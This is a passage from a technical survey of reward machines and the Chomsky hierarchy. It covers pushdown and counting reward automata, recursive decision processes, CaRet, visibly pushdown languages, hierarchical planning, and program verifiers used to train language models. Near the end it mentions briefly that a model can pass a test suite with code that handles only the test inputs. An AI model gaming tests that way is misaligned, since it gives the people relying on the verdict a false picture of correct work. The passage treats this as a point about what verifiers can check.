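To check this run, a machine pushes each outward move onto its stack. After the agent reaches the treasure, the machine compares each move with the top symbol and removes that symbol if the two are opposites. The table shows the top of the stack on the left.

| Move out | Stack afterwards | Move back | Stack afterwards |
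|---|---|---|---|
| u | u | l | uruu |
| u | uu | d | ruu |
| r | ruu | l | uu |
| u | uruu | d | u |
| r | ruruu | d | empty |

The five outward moves each add a symbol to the stack, the treasure leaves the stack unchanged, and the five homeward moves empty it. At each step home, the robot must undo the most recent move it has not yet undone, which is the symbol on top. A queue returns the oldest symbol first, so it would supply the opening u when the robot has to undo the final r.

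A finite automaton would need 4¹⁰ states, more than a million, just for outward routes of ten moves, by the same counting argument as for the landmarks. Varricchione and colleagues' machine needs only four states for routes of any length.

Their labelling function outputs the robot's action, not its change of position. If the robot tries to move up into a wall, it stays where it is, but u still goes on the stack. The robot must therefore move down from that cell on the way back, which may take it off its route.

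### A reward machine with a stack

A pushdown reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, Σ, Γ, Z, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. The states U, the initial state u₀ and the terminal states F are as in an ordinary reward machine, and Σ contains the letters that the labelling function can output. The new parts are:

- Γ, a finite alphabet of stack symbols, and Z, the symbol on the stack at the start;
- δᵤ, which takes a state, a letter and the top stack symbol, and gives the next state and a string to put in place of that symbol;
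- δᵣ, which takes the same three inputs and gives a reward.

Replacing the top symbol with the empty string removes it, and replacing it with a longer string adds symbols. The machine can also make silent moves, which change its state or stack without reading a letter.

The product process now has states ⟨s, u, ζ⟩, where ζ is the whole content of the stack. Its transition probabilities are

P(⟨s′, u′, ζ′⟩ | ⟨s, u, ζ⟩, a) = T(s′ | s, a) if the letter L(s, a, s′) takes the machine from ⟨u, ζ⟩ to ⟨u′, ζ′⟩, and 0 otherwise.

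The reward is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′), z), where z is the top symbol of ζ, so it is Markov in the product process. Because the stack can grow without limit, the product process has infinitely many states. But δᵣ has finitely many inputs, so the rewards are bounded. Value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates each state's value from those of its successors, therefore still converges to the optimal values if the discount factor is below 1. To run it on a computer, a designer has to limit the height of the stack, for instance to what it can reach in one episode.

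### Why the machine cannot guess

Varricchione and colleagues require the machine to be deterministic. It must have at most one move for each combination of state, letter and top stack symbol. If it can move without reading a letter from some state and top symbol, it must have no move there that reads one. As with ordinary reward machines, the agent needs one definite reward at each step. A nondeterministic automaton might not provide one, because which of its possible moves was right may depend on later letters.

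A deterministic machine can reward marked palindromes. These are strings of the form σxσᴿ, where σ is any string over two letters, σᴿ is σ reversed, and x marks the middle. The return trip past arches and benches was an example, with the delivery as x.

Without the mark, the machine would have to find the middle itself. Suppose the robot earns a reward whenever its run so far is a palindrome of even length. It earns one after abba, and the machine can confirm this by matching the last two letters with the first two, which empties the stack. But abbaabba is also a palindrome, and to check its second half the machine needs all four letters of the first half on the stack. After the fourth letter, it can't tell whether it has already passed the middle or has just reached it. By a standard theorem, no deterministic pushdown automaton recognises the language of even-length palindromes, although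 a nondeterministic one can by guessing the middle.

Pushdown reward machines therefore cover only the deterministic context-free languages, not all of Type 2. Alechina and Logan say the machines cover context-free languages in general, which is too strong. The machines are limited because they have one stack and read the run only once. A program that stored the whole run could check at every step whether it was a palindrome and give the reward on time.

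In *Recursive Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) let the agent make the guess, as they had done earlier for Büchi automata. In their test, a robot on a 3 × 3 grid must reach the centre with a sequence of moves that is a palindrome of even length. This is possible because a move into a wall leaves the robot in place. From the middle of the left edge, for example, the moves l, r, r, l succeed because the first has no effect. The agent uses a special action to mark the middle of the palindrome, and later its end. It earns 50 for success, loses 5 for an action that makes success impossible, and loses 1 at every other step. Their learning algorithm found an optimal policy, while a standard deep Q-network did not find a good one.

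Giving the agent this choice cannot earn it an undeserved reward, since no guess makes the automaton accept a non-palindrome. The task also suits the method because the robot chooses the letters itself and can plan the middle in advance, which it could not do if the letters were random.

### How much of the stack the policy needs

A full-policy chooses actions based on the environment's state, the machine's state and the entire stack, while a top-k-policy uses the same two states but only the top k symbols of the stack. The machine keeps the whole stack in both cases, so it issues the same rewards. In the maze, k = 1 is enough, because on the way back the top symbol alone determines the next move.

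To count the stacks that a policy may have to distinguish, let n be the length of an episode, m the most symbols that one move can add, and e the most silent moves that can add symbols between two letters. The stack then gains at most m(e + 1) symbols per step and never holds more than N = nm(e + 1). With |Γ| different symbols, where |Γ| is at least 2, the number of possible stacks is

1 + |Γ| + |Γ|² + … + |Γ|ᴺ = (|Γ|ᴺ⁺¹ − 1)/(|Γ| − 1).

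Varricchione and colleagues prove in their first theorem that a full-policy can be larger than a policy for the environment alone by a factor of order |Γ|^N, where N = nm(e+1). In their second theorem, the factor for a top-k-policy is of order |Γ|ᵏ, which does not depend on the length of the episode. With only one stack symbol, the exact counts are N + 1 and k + 1.

In the maze, each step adds at most one of four directions, so N = n. Leaving aside the initial symbol, the numbers of stacks are:

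| Steps in the episode | Whole stack | Top symbol | Top two symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,365 | 5 | 21 |
| 10 | 1,398,101 | 5 | 21 |
| 20 | about 1.47 trillion | 5 | 21 |

For a maze of 100 cells, a top-1 table needs 100 × 5 × 4 = 2,000 entries for each state of the machine. The figures for the whole stack are upper bounds. If the moves are reliable, a given sequence of moves leads to only one cell, so many pairs of cell and stack never occur. A whole-stack table still needs entries for every stack that does occur.

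Varricchione and colleagues give a condition under which the best top-k-policies do as well as the best full-policies. Two product states are k-equivalent if they have the same environment state, machine state and top k stack symbols. The condition is that value iteration with the full stack gives any two k-equivalent states the same value and the same set of optimal actions.

The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Suppose the treasure lies three cells to the right of the exit. One robot goes straight there with the moves rrr, and another takes a detour with rudrr. After one move back, both are in the same cell with r on top of the stack, and both should move left. But the first robot needs two more moves to reach the exit, and the second needs four. With a reward of 1 at the exit and γ = 0.9, their states have values 0.9 and 0.729, so the maze fails the condition for k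 = 1. The policy would still lose nothing if k-equivalent states always shared at least one optimal action.

The test also takes a lot of computation, because it works through the table that a top-k-policy is meant to avoid. It requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not have. A designer can run the test on a small version of the task, but the result may not hold for larger versions.

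A small cleaning task shows how a policy can do worse when it sees only part of the stack. The stack starts with one to five paint symbols, one for each stain, and the agent can ask for one to five units of soap at a time. Each request for i units carries a penalty of i/(i + 1). For five stains, the total penalty is 5/6 if the agent asks for five units at once, but 2.5 if it asks for one unit five times. Varricchione and colleagues trained five agents, which saw between one and five symbols. The more symbols an agent saw, the better it did, and only the one that saw all five reached the best possible result.

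### Treasures, deliveries and moving balls

The grid experiments used Q-learning, with regular test episodes during training. In MultipleTreasureMaze, the robot first finds a safe location. It then collects treasures one at a time, retracing its steps to the safe location after each one. When it has them all, it retraces its original path to the exit. The path from the exit stays at the bottom of the stack, while the path to each treasure goes on top and comes off again. Varricchione and colleagues compared an agent that saw only the top symbol with one that saw the whole stack, on 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 mazes. Only the agent that saw just the top symbol learned the task, and it did so in both mazes. The other agent probably failed because its Q-table was too large to fill in the time available.

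DeliverWorld is a 20 × 20 grid with several kinds of destination, such as shopping malls and clothing stores. At the start of each episode, an event gives the sequence of kinds to visit, drawn at random from a fixed set. Some agents used plain Q-learning and others a hierarchical method, in which a high-level policy chooses between skills that see only the top symbol. With eight deliveries in both training and testing, the outcomes were:

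| Agent sees | Plain Q-learning | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|
| Top symbol | reliable by the end | reliable by the end |
| Top two symbols | poor | reliable, and fastest to learn |
| Whole stack | no progress | improved, but not reliable |

Seeing two symbols probably helps the hierarchical agent because it can choose a mall close to a clothing store if a clothing store comes next.

In a second version, Varricchione and colleagues trained only agents that saw the top one or two symbols of the stack. The agents practised on four deliveries and were tested on eight. Both hierarchical agents learned to complete all eight consistently, at about the same pace. The plain Q-learning agents improved but did not reach that level. The limited view of the stack helps to explain why practice on short tasks can be enough. When a mall comes next, a top-1-policy receives the same information about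 the stack whether three deliveries or seven will follow.

The last test used a variant of the water world. The agent must first touch eight balls numbered 2 to 9, and each touch adds "even" or "odd" to the stack. It must then empty the stack by touching ball 0 or ball 1, depending on whether the top symbol is "even" or "odd". Varricchione and colleagues compared three agents trained with proximal policy optimization, a standard deep learning method. One had the pushdown reward machine and observed the top stack symbol. The other two had no machine, but one of them used a recurrent network, which can learn to retain information from earlier steps.

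On a 17 × 17 map, the agent with the machine succeeded almost at once. The recurrent agent improved considerably but remained erratic, and the third agent improved only towards the end. On a 20 × 20 map, the agent with the machine succeeded consistently from the 20th training episode onward, and neither of the others learned the task.

These results support the use of an explicit memory, but they don't show that it has to be a stack. Four of the eight numbers are even and four are odd, so their parities can occur in only 70 orders, and an ordinary reward machine with a few hundred states could reward the same behaviour. The delivery task is also regular, since it has a fixed set of sequences. None of the experiments includes an ordinary reward machine for comparison. For goals of this size, a stack allows a short description and a small policy, but it is necessary only for goals without a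 length limit.

Q-learning with a top-k-policy has no general guarantee of finding the best policy, because two situations that look alike to the agent can have different symbols further down the stack. There is also no counterfactual method yet like the one for reward machines; Varricchione and colleagues leave that to future work. An ordinary machine has a short list of states to imagine, but a pushdown machine has unlimited possible stacks. Imagining only the top symbol is not enough, because once the machine removes it, the agent needs to know what was underneath.

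### Recursive decision processes

The stack can also be part of the environment. Hahn and colleagues study recursive Markov decision processes, in which several component processes can call one another or themselves. When the agent enters a "box" inside one component, the process stores that box on a call stack and continues from an entry point of the component that the box stands for. When the process reaches an exit point of that component, it removes the box from the stack and resumes where the call was made. Such processes are equivalent to decision processes with an unlimited stack.

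Hahn and colleagues suggest recursive processes as a way to build context-free reward machines. In one example, a robot must reach a target without draining its battery. Each step at a charging station adds a unit of charge, and every action uses one. Adding a unit makes a call and using a unit returns from one, so the height of the call stack is the battery level, and the stack acts only as a counter. Hahn and colleagues state that recursive processes can express any context-free requirement, but Varricchione and colleagues note that they give no formal argument and leave the exact relation to pushdown reward machines open.

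When the agent enters a component, the Recursive Q-learning algorithm estimates the total future reward that will follow from each exit and uses those estimates in place of the stack. Suppose a component has two exits. One action leads to the first exit with a reward of −5, and another leads to the second exit with a reward of 0. If the exits have values of 10 and 4, the first action is better, with a total of 5 compared with 4. If the values are 7 and 4, the second action is better, with a total of 4 compared with 2. The same behaviour is optimal for any two stacks that give the exits the same values. Only the differences between these values affect which action is best, so the algorithm subtracts the smallest value from all of them.

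Unlike a cut after k symbols, this summary loses nothing if the exit values are correct. But the values are real numbers that the agent must learn at the same time as its policy. Hahn and colleagues prove convergence if every component has a single exit or if the process is deterministic. They do not prove it for the general problem, which is undecidable.

With a single exit, the best choice inside a component does not depend on the stack at all, because the same thing follows whatever the agent does there. One test concerns a computing service whose interrupt routine has two exits, but the routine reaches the second only if the agent pays to raise the task's priority. The best policy never pays, so only one exit is in use. Each run of the routine then costs 0.01, and with probability 0.3 an interruption causes two more runs. Its value h therefore satisfies

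h = −0.01 + 0.3 × 2h,

which gives h = −0.025, although the calls can nest to any depth. Recursive Q-learning quickly found the best policy for the whole service, worth about −5.34. Ordinary Q-learning, which treated calls and returns as ordinary moves, kept fluctuating around a worse one.

### A temporal logic of calls and returns

Programs with recursive procedures also led to a temporal logic that goes beyond regular goals. Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan, in *A Temporal Logic of Nested Calls and Returns*, introduced CaRet in 2004 to check such programs. It extends LTL to infinite runs in which every step carries one of three tags: a call, a return or an internal step. Two of its operators follow the nesting of calls:

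- the abstract next operator, Xᵃ, jumps from a call to its matching return, and from any other step to the next one, unless that is a return, in which case Xᵃφ is false;
- the caller operator goes back to the most recent call that has not yet returned.

Suppose a robot must leave the light in every room as it found it, and some rooms open off others. Entering a room is a call, leaving it is the matching return, and the event "light" concerns the room in question. The goal is

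G((call ∧ light) → Xᵃ light) ∧ G((call ∧ ¬light) → Xᵃ ¬light).

If the robot enters a dark office, visits a lit storeroom inside it and comes out again, the formula checks each visit separately. A recogniser has to store one light setting for every room the robot is still in and retrieve the most recent one first. The layout of a building limits how many settings it must store, whereas a recursive program can nest calls to any depth.

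The caller operator lets formulas express conditions on the stack itself. In examples from Alur and colleagues, module A may run only if module B is among the pending calls, and a critical procedure may start only if every procedure on the stack has the necessary privilege. But CaRet can't express every property of the stack. For instance, no formula can require the stack's height to stay below some limit without naming the limit. *Model Checking Temporal Properties of Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (2021) applies CaRet to programs that combine recursion with chance, as Hahn and colleagues' environments do.

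### When the events control the stack

In CaRet, the tags show when a call begins or ends, so the input determines when a recogniser uses its stack. *Visibly Pushdown Languages* (Alur and Madhusudan, 2005) defines a class of languages based on this property. It divides the alphabet into calls, returns and local letters. A visibly pushdown automaton must add one symbol to its stack when it reads a call, remove one when it reads a return, and leave the stack unchanged when it reads a local letter. A language is visibly pushdown, for a given division of the alphabet, if such an automaton recognises it.

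The parcel goal pⁿqⁿ from the section on reward machines is visibly pushdown if pickups are calls and deliveries are returns. Under the same division, qⁿpⁿ is not, because the deliveries come while the stack is still empty. The goal "equal numbers of pickups and deliveries in any order" is not visibly pushdown under any division, because the automaton must add a symbol for a delivery when deliveries are ahead and remove one when pickups are ahead. A deterministic pushdown automaton can do this, so it recognises the goal.

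The maze goal is not visibly pushdown either. The letter u adds a symbol on the way out and removes one on the way back, so no fixed division of the alphabet works. The designer can solve this by using different events for outward and homeward moves. The labelling function then needs to track only whether the robot has found the treasure. Alur and Madhusudan prove that every context-free language becomes visibly pushdown if each letter also shows what the stack should do. For unmarked palindromes, however, the labelling function would have to locate the middle, which was the original difficulty.

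Visibly pushdown languages keep two useful properties of regular languages that context-free languages lack. First, every nondeterministic automaton for them has a deterministic equivalent, with up to about 2^(n²) states if the original has n. A designer can therefore turn any visibly pushdown goal on finite runs into a pushdown reward machine, even when starting from a nondeterministic automaton. Second, the intersection and complement of these languages are also visibly pushdown, as long as all of them divide the alphabet the same way, so a designer can combine goals with "and" and "not". Intersection works because the two automata add and remove symbols at the same moments and can share one stack of paired symbols.

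On infinite runs, a nondeterministic visibly pushdown automaton cannot always be made deterministic. For example, a nondeterministic Büchi automaton of this kind can recognise the runs whose stack returns infinitely often to some height or below. It does this by guessing when the stack will never again fall below its current height. Alur and Madhusudan prove that no deterministic visibly pushdown automaton can recognise these runs, even with a more flexible acceptance test.

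### Hierarchies without recursion

A call stack does not always add expressive power. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) lets one reward machine call another. In its Minecraft-like world, a machine for making a book calls one for making paper and another for making leather. But no machine may call itself, directly or through others, so each appears on the call stack at most once. This allows only finitely many stacks, and the paper proves that a single ordinary reward machine can always replace the hierarchy. These hierarchies therefore express only regular goals.

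The ban rules out the recursion that the maze task requires. The rule P → uPd describes a machine that reads u, calls itself, and then reads d. Each unfinished call would have to stay on the stack until the robot made the matching move home.

The hierarchy of machines does make descriptions shorter. If the first machine waits for one delivery and each later machine calls the previous one twice, the tenth requires 2⁹ = 512 deliveries. The ten machines have 29 states in total, while a single machine for the same task needs 513. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that this gap can grow exponentially with the number of levels.

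Shorter machines are also easier to learn from examples. For the task of making a bucket and filling it with milk, the paper's method learned a hierarchy in 1.5 seconds on average and an equivalent single machine in 3.2 seconds. Three earlier methods for learning single machines took between 17 and 348 seconds. The skills learned for simpler tasks also helped the agent find its first successful runs of harder ones. In a grid of four rooms with lava, an agent without those skills needed 128 times as many episodes to collect enough successful runs of the milk task.

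## Counters, context-sensitive goals and reward programs

A pushdown reward machine can reward n pickups followed by n deliveries, pⁿqⁿ, but it uses its stack only as a counter for this task, since every symbol on the stack is the same. Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023) replace the stack with counters in *Counting Reward Automata*. With two counters and unlimited time, such a machine can compute anything a Turing machine can, but it can use very little of that power if it has to issue a reward after every action.

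A counting reward automaton with k counters is a tuple ⟨U, F, Σ, Δ, δ, λ, u₀⟩. The states U, the terminal states F and the initial state u₀ are as in a reward machine, and each letter in Σ is a set of events. The other parts are:

- δ, which takes a state, a letter and k bits that show which counters are at zero, and gives the next state and an integer to add to each counter;
- λ, which takes the same inputs and gives a reward function of (s, a, s′) from the set Δ.

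Both functions also accept the empty string in place of a letter, so the automaton can make silent moves, which read no input. The counters hold non-negative integers, and the automaton can directly test only whether a counter is zero. The example below uses the constant version, in which λ gives a number instead of a function.

### Counting letters on a grid

Bester and colleagues' running example is LetterEnv, a small grid in which some cells carry letters. One cell shows A for the robot's first N visits and B afterwards, and another always shows C. The robot must produce the sequence AᴺBCᴺ, where N varies from episode to episode. (The 2023 paper draws N uniformly from all the natural numbers, which is impossible. Bester (2024), in *Counting Reward Automata*, a master's thesis with the same title, uses a geometric distribution instead.)

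The automaton has two working states and one counter. The table leaves out steps that change nothing, such as those on empty cells.

| State | Letter | Counter before | Change | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | A | any value | +1 | Counting up | 0 |
| Counting up | B | above zero | none | Counting down | 0 |
| Counting down | C | above zero | −1 | Counting down | 0 |
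| Counting down | any | zero | none | End | 1 |

On the run AABCC, the counter rises from 0 to 2 over the two As, stays at 2 for the B, and falls back to 0 over the two Cs. The move to End is separate. If that move is silent, the reward arrives with the second C. Bester and colleagues' learning algorithms make one move per action, so with them the reward arrives one step later.

The best policy does not depend on the count, even though the reward does. The robot can keep visiting the first cell until it reads B, then keep visiting C until the automaton ends the episode at the right moment. The robot needs to know only which working state the automaton is in.

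### One counter, one stack, two counters

A counter is a stack with one kind of symbol above a bottom marker. Varricchione and colleagues use this to translate any automaton with one counter into a pushdown reward machine. The machine adds m by pushing m symbols in a single move, but it subtracts m through a series of silent moves because it can remove only one symbol at a time.

The reverse translation is not always possible, so one counter is strictly weaker than one stack. For the return trip past arches and benches, a recogniser must be in a different configuration after each of the 2ᵐ outward routes with m landmarks. With one counter, the number of configurations grows only in proportion to m, because the counter can grow by at most a fixed amount per letter. Silent moves do not remove this limit. A long enough series of them repeats a state, and the machine then repeats the same cycle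 unless the counter reaches zero. If the cycle raises the counter, it never ends and the machine reads no more letters.

By contrast, a machine with two counters is as powerful as a Turing machine, as Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s. The proof turns the Turing machine's tape into numbers in three steps.

A Turing machine's tape is equivalent to two stacks, one for the symbols to the left of the head and one for the rest. Moving the head takes a symbol off one stack and puts it on the other.

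Each stack then becomes a number in base 3, with the digit 1 for an arch and 2 for a bench. Pushing the digit x turns s into 3s + x, so the route abb gives 1, then 5, then 17. Dividing by 3 removes the top symbol, and the remainder is its digit. A counter machine cannot multiply in one move, so it repeatedly subtracts 1 from one counter and adds 3 to another until the first reaches zero. Two stacks therefore need three counters, one for each stack and one for intermediate results.

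Finally, two counters can replace these three. One holds the values i, j and k as the single number 2ⁱ3ʲ5ᵏ, and the other provides working space. Adding 1 to i doubles the number, and i is zero if the number is odd.

This encoding makes the machine very slow. With abb on one stack and the other two counters at zero, the packed number is 2¹⁷, or 131,072. Adding another arch, the fourth landmark of the walk, changes 17 to 52, so the packed number must rise to 2⁵². The last doubling alone takes 2⁵¹ silent moves, about 2.3 quadrillion.

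### What one move per action leaves

Bester and colleagues' claim that their automata can model any reward function expressible as a formal language is too strong. It cannot be literally true, because most formal languages have no grammar of any type. They evidently mean Type 0 languages, but even among these, only the decidable ones guarantee a reward at every step. If the goal is "deliver only if the program on the slip halts", the automaton's silent moves may never end, and the agent then never receives a reward for its last action, not even 0.

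Bester therefore narrows the claim to decidable languages. He calls the corresponding class of rewards "type-0", although Chomsky's Type 0 also contains undecidable languages. He recommends counter machines because they have Turing power and can update once after each interaction with the environment. But their Turing power depends on unlimited silent moves (steps that read no input), so a designer can't have both advantages at once.

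Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg, in *Counter Machines and Counter Languages* (1968), say that an automaton works in real time if it makes one move per letter. Their machines read a letter in "polling" states but not in "autonomous" states. If each move adds at most c to a counter, then after m letters a real-time machine with q states and k counters has at most q(cm + 1)ᵏ possible configurations. This bound is polynomial in m, while the number of outward routes is 2ᵐ. For any number of counters, some routes are therefore too long for a real-time machine to check.

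Fischer and colleagues use this argument to show that a machine with k counters needs on the order of 2^(n/2k) steps to recognise palindromes of odd length n. For example, a machine with four states and two counters can distinguish all outward routes of 40 landmarks only if one of its counters can reach at least 524,287. The machine is slow because it reads the run only once. If it could go back over the run, it could store about log₂ m landmarks at a time as a number, move to the matching stretch and compare the two, which would take on the order of n²/log n steps.

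So a counting reward automaton that makes one move per action cannot reward the maze task, where the robot must come back the way it went, while a pushdown reward machine with four states can. But the counting automaton can reward some goals that no machine with a single stack can. Suppose the robot must finish on the square where it started, by any route, and every move succeeds. One counter tracks the difference between the numbers of up and down moves, another does the same for left and right, and the automaton's state records whether each difference is positive or negative. This goal is not context-free, since it includes the runs uⁿlᵐdⁿrᵐ, whose two pairs of matching numbers cross. So neither kind of machine can replace the other.

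Real-time counter machines are weak because their counters store little information. Fischer and colleagues prove that counters with values up to S can do the same work as a Turing machine's tape of length log S. After 1,000 steps of adding one, a counter's value fits in ten binary digits, while recording the outward route itself takes up to 1,000. *An Optimal Simulation of Counter Machines* (Vitanyi, 1985) shows that one tape head can simulate any number of counters in real time using logarithmic space. *Time-Restricted Sequence Generation*, by Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg, shows that real-time Turing machines are strictly more powerful than real-time counter machines.

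For learning, Bester and colleagues also fix a maximum episode length H. Multiplying H by the largest amount that a move can add gives an upper limit for each counter, which makes the product process finite. This limit holds only if the automaton makes no silent additions. Bester proves that an ordinary reward machine can replace any counting reward automaton in such episodes, with one state for each combination of the automaton's state and counter values. The goal is therefore regular within the episode, and the counters shorten its description. For example, an automaton with three working states and two counters that go up to 100 becomes a machine with 3 × 101² = 30,603 working states.

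### Letters, mail and moving targets

The first experiment of the 2023 paper used the task AᴺBCDᴺ. Bester and colleagues trained one counting automaton for all values of N and a separate reward machine for each N. The counting automaton was trained with counterfactual updates, which now cover every combination of machine state and counter value. It needed far fewer interactions on average over 40 trials. But sharing experience across all values of N gave it an obvious advantage over the separately trained reward machines, so the result is weak evidence that counters themselves help.

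The thesis makes a fairer comparison. Bester drew N from 1 to 3 in the letter task and compared the counting automaton with a reward machine that covers the same range. Over 100,000 steps, both learned at almost the same pace and much faster than plain Q-learning. Bester had predicted the similar pace with a proof that the two machines' configurations correspond one to one, so each real step produces the same counterfactual updates for both.

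In the second task, set in the office world, the robot must collect all the mail, make one coffee for each item, and deliver everything. It fails if it breaks a decoration or gets a number wrong. Successful runs have the pattern mⁿcⁿdⁿ, which is not context-free. Two counters are enough to track it. Each coffee lowers the first and raises the second, and each delivery lowers the second. The automaton has three working states for any amount of mail, while the reward machine needs more states for each extra item. Bester and colleagues had to write a program to generate the reward machines, and they found the results hard to check for mistakes. This is the strongest practical argument for counters, since a designer can't read through a machine with several thousand states.

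In the thesis, Bester also trained neural networks on PuckWorld, where a puck must follow three moving targets in a set order, for N steps each, while staying away from a pursuer. When the only reward came at the end, the agent with a counting automaton learned faster than the agent with a reward machine, and both learned faster than a standard deep Q-network. Bester attributes the gap between the first two to the counting automaton's agent updating its network several times per step. A designer could train the reward machine's agent the same way.

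Counterfactual updates take a lot of computation when there are many counter values. With two working states and one counter that goes up to 100, each step causes about 200 updates. With the three states and two counters of the example above, each step causes 30,603. Bester suggests making updates only for counter values that the agent has already encountered.

### Counters against stacks

Varricchione and colleagues compared stacks with counters on LetterEnv and on 1-TreasureMaze, the task of retracing a path from a treasure. In their version of LetterEnv, each visit to A turns the cell into B with probability ½. They trained two agents with a stack, one of which saw only the top symbol, and two with counters, one of which used counterfactual updates.

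| Agent | LetterEnv | 5 × 5 maze | 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, sees top symbol | among the best | learned | learned |
| Stack, sees everything | improved late | learned | failed |
| Counters, plain Q-learning | improved late | learned | failed |
| Counters, counterfactual updates | among the best, less steady | failed | failed |

In LetterEnv, a stack with one useful symbol holds the same information as a counter, so it makes sense that the two plain Q-learning agents that saw their full memory performed alike. The agent that saw only the top symbol had far less to learn because the best policy does not depend on the count.

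In the maze, the counters must hold the whole path. Varricchione and colleagues encode it in base 4, with up, down, left and right as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and add 4ⁱ times the direction's value at step i. The automaton can add only fixed amounts, so it adds 4 repeatedly. A move to the right at step 10 adds 3 × 4¹⁰, which takes 786,432 additions. Each episode also had a real-time limit, and Varricchione and colleagues think these additions probably used it up in the larger mazes and ended episodes early. Counterfactual updates made the problem worse, because the number of possible counter values grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

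Two theorems describe the same drawback as growth in policy size. Theorem 3 gives an upper bound. Every deterministic context-free task has a counting reward automaton whose policy grows by no more than the bound for a policy that sees the whole stack. Theorem 4 gives a lower bound for one such task, marked palindromes. However many counters the automaton has, the size of its policy must grow at least as fast as 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the episode. The size of a policy that sees the top k symbols of a stack does not grow with n.

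The theorems compare a policy that takes all of its counters as input with one that takes a small part of its stack, but a policy could also take only part of a counter. In the base-3 encoding above, the remainder after division by 3 is the top symbol, so a policy that took only the remainder would be as small as a top-1-policy. The automaton would still have to make the silent moves. Varricchione and colleagues recommend choosing case by case, and prefer the stack only when its top few symbols are enough to act well. For pⁿqⁿ, both kinds of policy grow only linearly.

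### Why repeating a route defeats one stack

In the inspection round, the robot walks a route, reports at a desk (d) and repeats the route in the same order. The pumping lemma shows that no context-free grammar can generate exactly these runs. In the derivation of a long run, some nonterminal X must occur within its own expansion, so that X becomes vXy for some strings v and y. The grammar can repeat this step any number of times, each time adding another v and another y to the run. By the lemma, v and y are not both empty and, for some fixed p, they lie within a stretch of at most p letters.

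Take the run aᵖbᵖdaᵖbᵖ. There are three places where v and y could be:

- If either contains d, repeating it gives a run with two reports.
- If both are on the same side of d, only one of the two walks gets longer.
- If they are on opposite sides, v consists of benches from the end of the first walk and y of arches from the start of the second, because nothing else lies within p letters of d on both sides. Repeating them adds benches to one walk and arches to the other.

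None of these gives a valid round, so the grammar cannot exist.

A second stack solves the problem. After the report, the machine moves every symbol from the first stack to the second, which reverses their order and puts the first landmark on top. This takes m silent moves for m landmarks. Real-time counters fail here, as on the return trip, because the machine must be in a different configuration after each of the 2ᵐ possible first walks.

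The mail-and-coffee task is also context-sensitive, but two real-time counters handle it easily. It requires remembering a number, while the inspection round requires remembering a list. A reward designer needs to know which kind of memory a task requires, and cannot tell this from the label "Type 1".

### Plans as formal languages

Planning researchers have their own ways to describe acceptable behaviour, which also fit into the Chomsky hierarchy. In *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems* (2014), Daniel Höller and colleagues treated the set of plans that solve a problem as a formal language whose letters are actions.

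In hierarchical task network planning, a planner starts with an abstract task, such as "explore the maze", and replaces it with subtasks until only actions remain. The replacement rules are called methods. If each method puts its subtasks in a fixed order and actions have no preconditions or effects, methods are context-free rules. For example, the rule P → uPd replaces "explore" (P) with "move up" (u), "explore" (P) and "move down" (d), in that order.

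Many methods leave the order partly open, so the planner can interleave two tasks. Suppose one task produces n parcel pickups (p) followed by n parcel deliveries (q), and the other produces m letter pickups (r) followed by m letter deliveries (s). The planner may do all the pickups before all the deliveries, which gives pⁿrᵐqⁿsᵐ. The parcel pair and the letter pair cross, as in the task of returning to the starting square, so the set of plans is no longer context-free. Höller and colleagues proved that hierarchical problems always give context-sensitive languages, and that those without preconditions and effects form a class strictly between Type 2 and Type 1.

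*Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages* (2016) extended the comparison to classical planning. A classical problem has finitely many states, so its plans form a regular language. The simplest version, where an action always adds the same facts and deletes the same facts, cannot express some regular languages, such as "press the button exactly twice". The second press adds and deletes the same facts as the first, so it changes nothing, and a goal that holds after two presses already holds after one.

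### Rewards written as programs

A designer can also write the reward in a language that has memory built in. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) introduces a kind of reward machine based on a language for checking a running program's events against a specification. The language's memory allows rewards that depend on counts or on conditions with parameters, which ordinary reward machines cannot express. "Return each book to the shelf it came from", with no limit on the number of shelves, would be such a condition.

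An ordinary program can go further. A few lines of Python are enough to check the return trip, the inspection round or unmarked palindromes.

Developers of language models now use programs to compute rewards on a large scale. The run is the text the model writes, and a program called a verifier scores it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training its model R1-Zero this way. One reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between two markers, which is a regular condition. For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with a stored one. For programming problems, the verifier compiled the model's program and ran it on test cases.

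The order slip example also applies to the last kind of reward, because a submitted program may never stop, and without a time limit it would never receive a score. A ten-second limit solves this by changing the goal to "pass the tests within ten seconds". A correct program that takes eleven seconds then fails, and a program close to the limit may pass on one computer and fail on another.

The limit also restricts which goals the verifier can check. If it has T steps for a text of any length, it can read at most the first T characters, so a finite automaton, possibly an enormous one, could give the same verdict. If the limit grows with the length of the text, for instance as its square, the verifier can still check palindromes and repeated routes of any length. It then covers only decidable goals, and for any computable limit, some decidable goals take longer to check. Full Turing power would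 require running without a limit, but then a training process that waits for every score might wait forever.

Passing a test suite is a different goal from being correct on every input, so a model can pass every test with a program that handles the test inputs and little else. Correctness on every input lies outside even Type 0. For any program P, we can build a second program that receives a number n, runs P for n steps, and gives the right answer only if P has not halted by then. The second program is correct on every input exactly when P never halts, so a recogniser for correct programs could be used to recognise programs that never halt, and no recogniser can do that.

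One way around this is to require the model to supply, as part of the run, a formal proof that its program is correct. The verifier then only has to check each line of the proof against the rules of the logic, which always terminates. The search for a proof may still fail, but the model does that search, not the verifier.

Language models can also write the reward. Bester and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a formal language for the task "collect exactly one item of mail and deliver it without breaking a decoration", and then for an automaton. The automaton was correct, although ChatGPT described it as having three states and then used a fourth for failed runs. The goal is regular, so the task doesn't need counters, and the counting automaton and the reward machine performed about equally well.

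In the 2023 Eureka system, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward functions in Python for simulated robots and revise them after each round of training. Python can express any computable reward, but these functions mostly took the simulator's current state as input, so their rewards were Markov.

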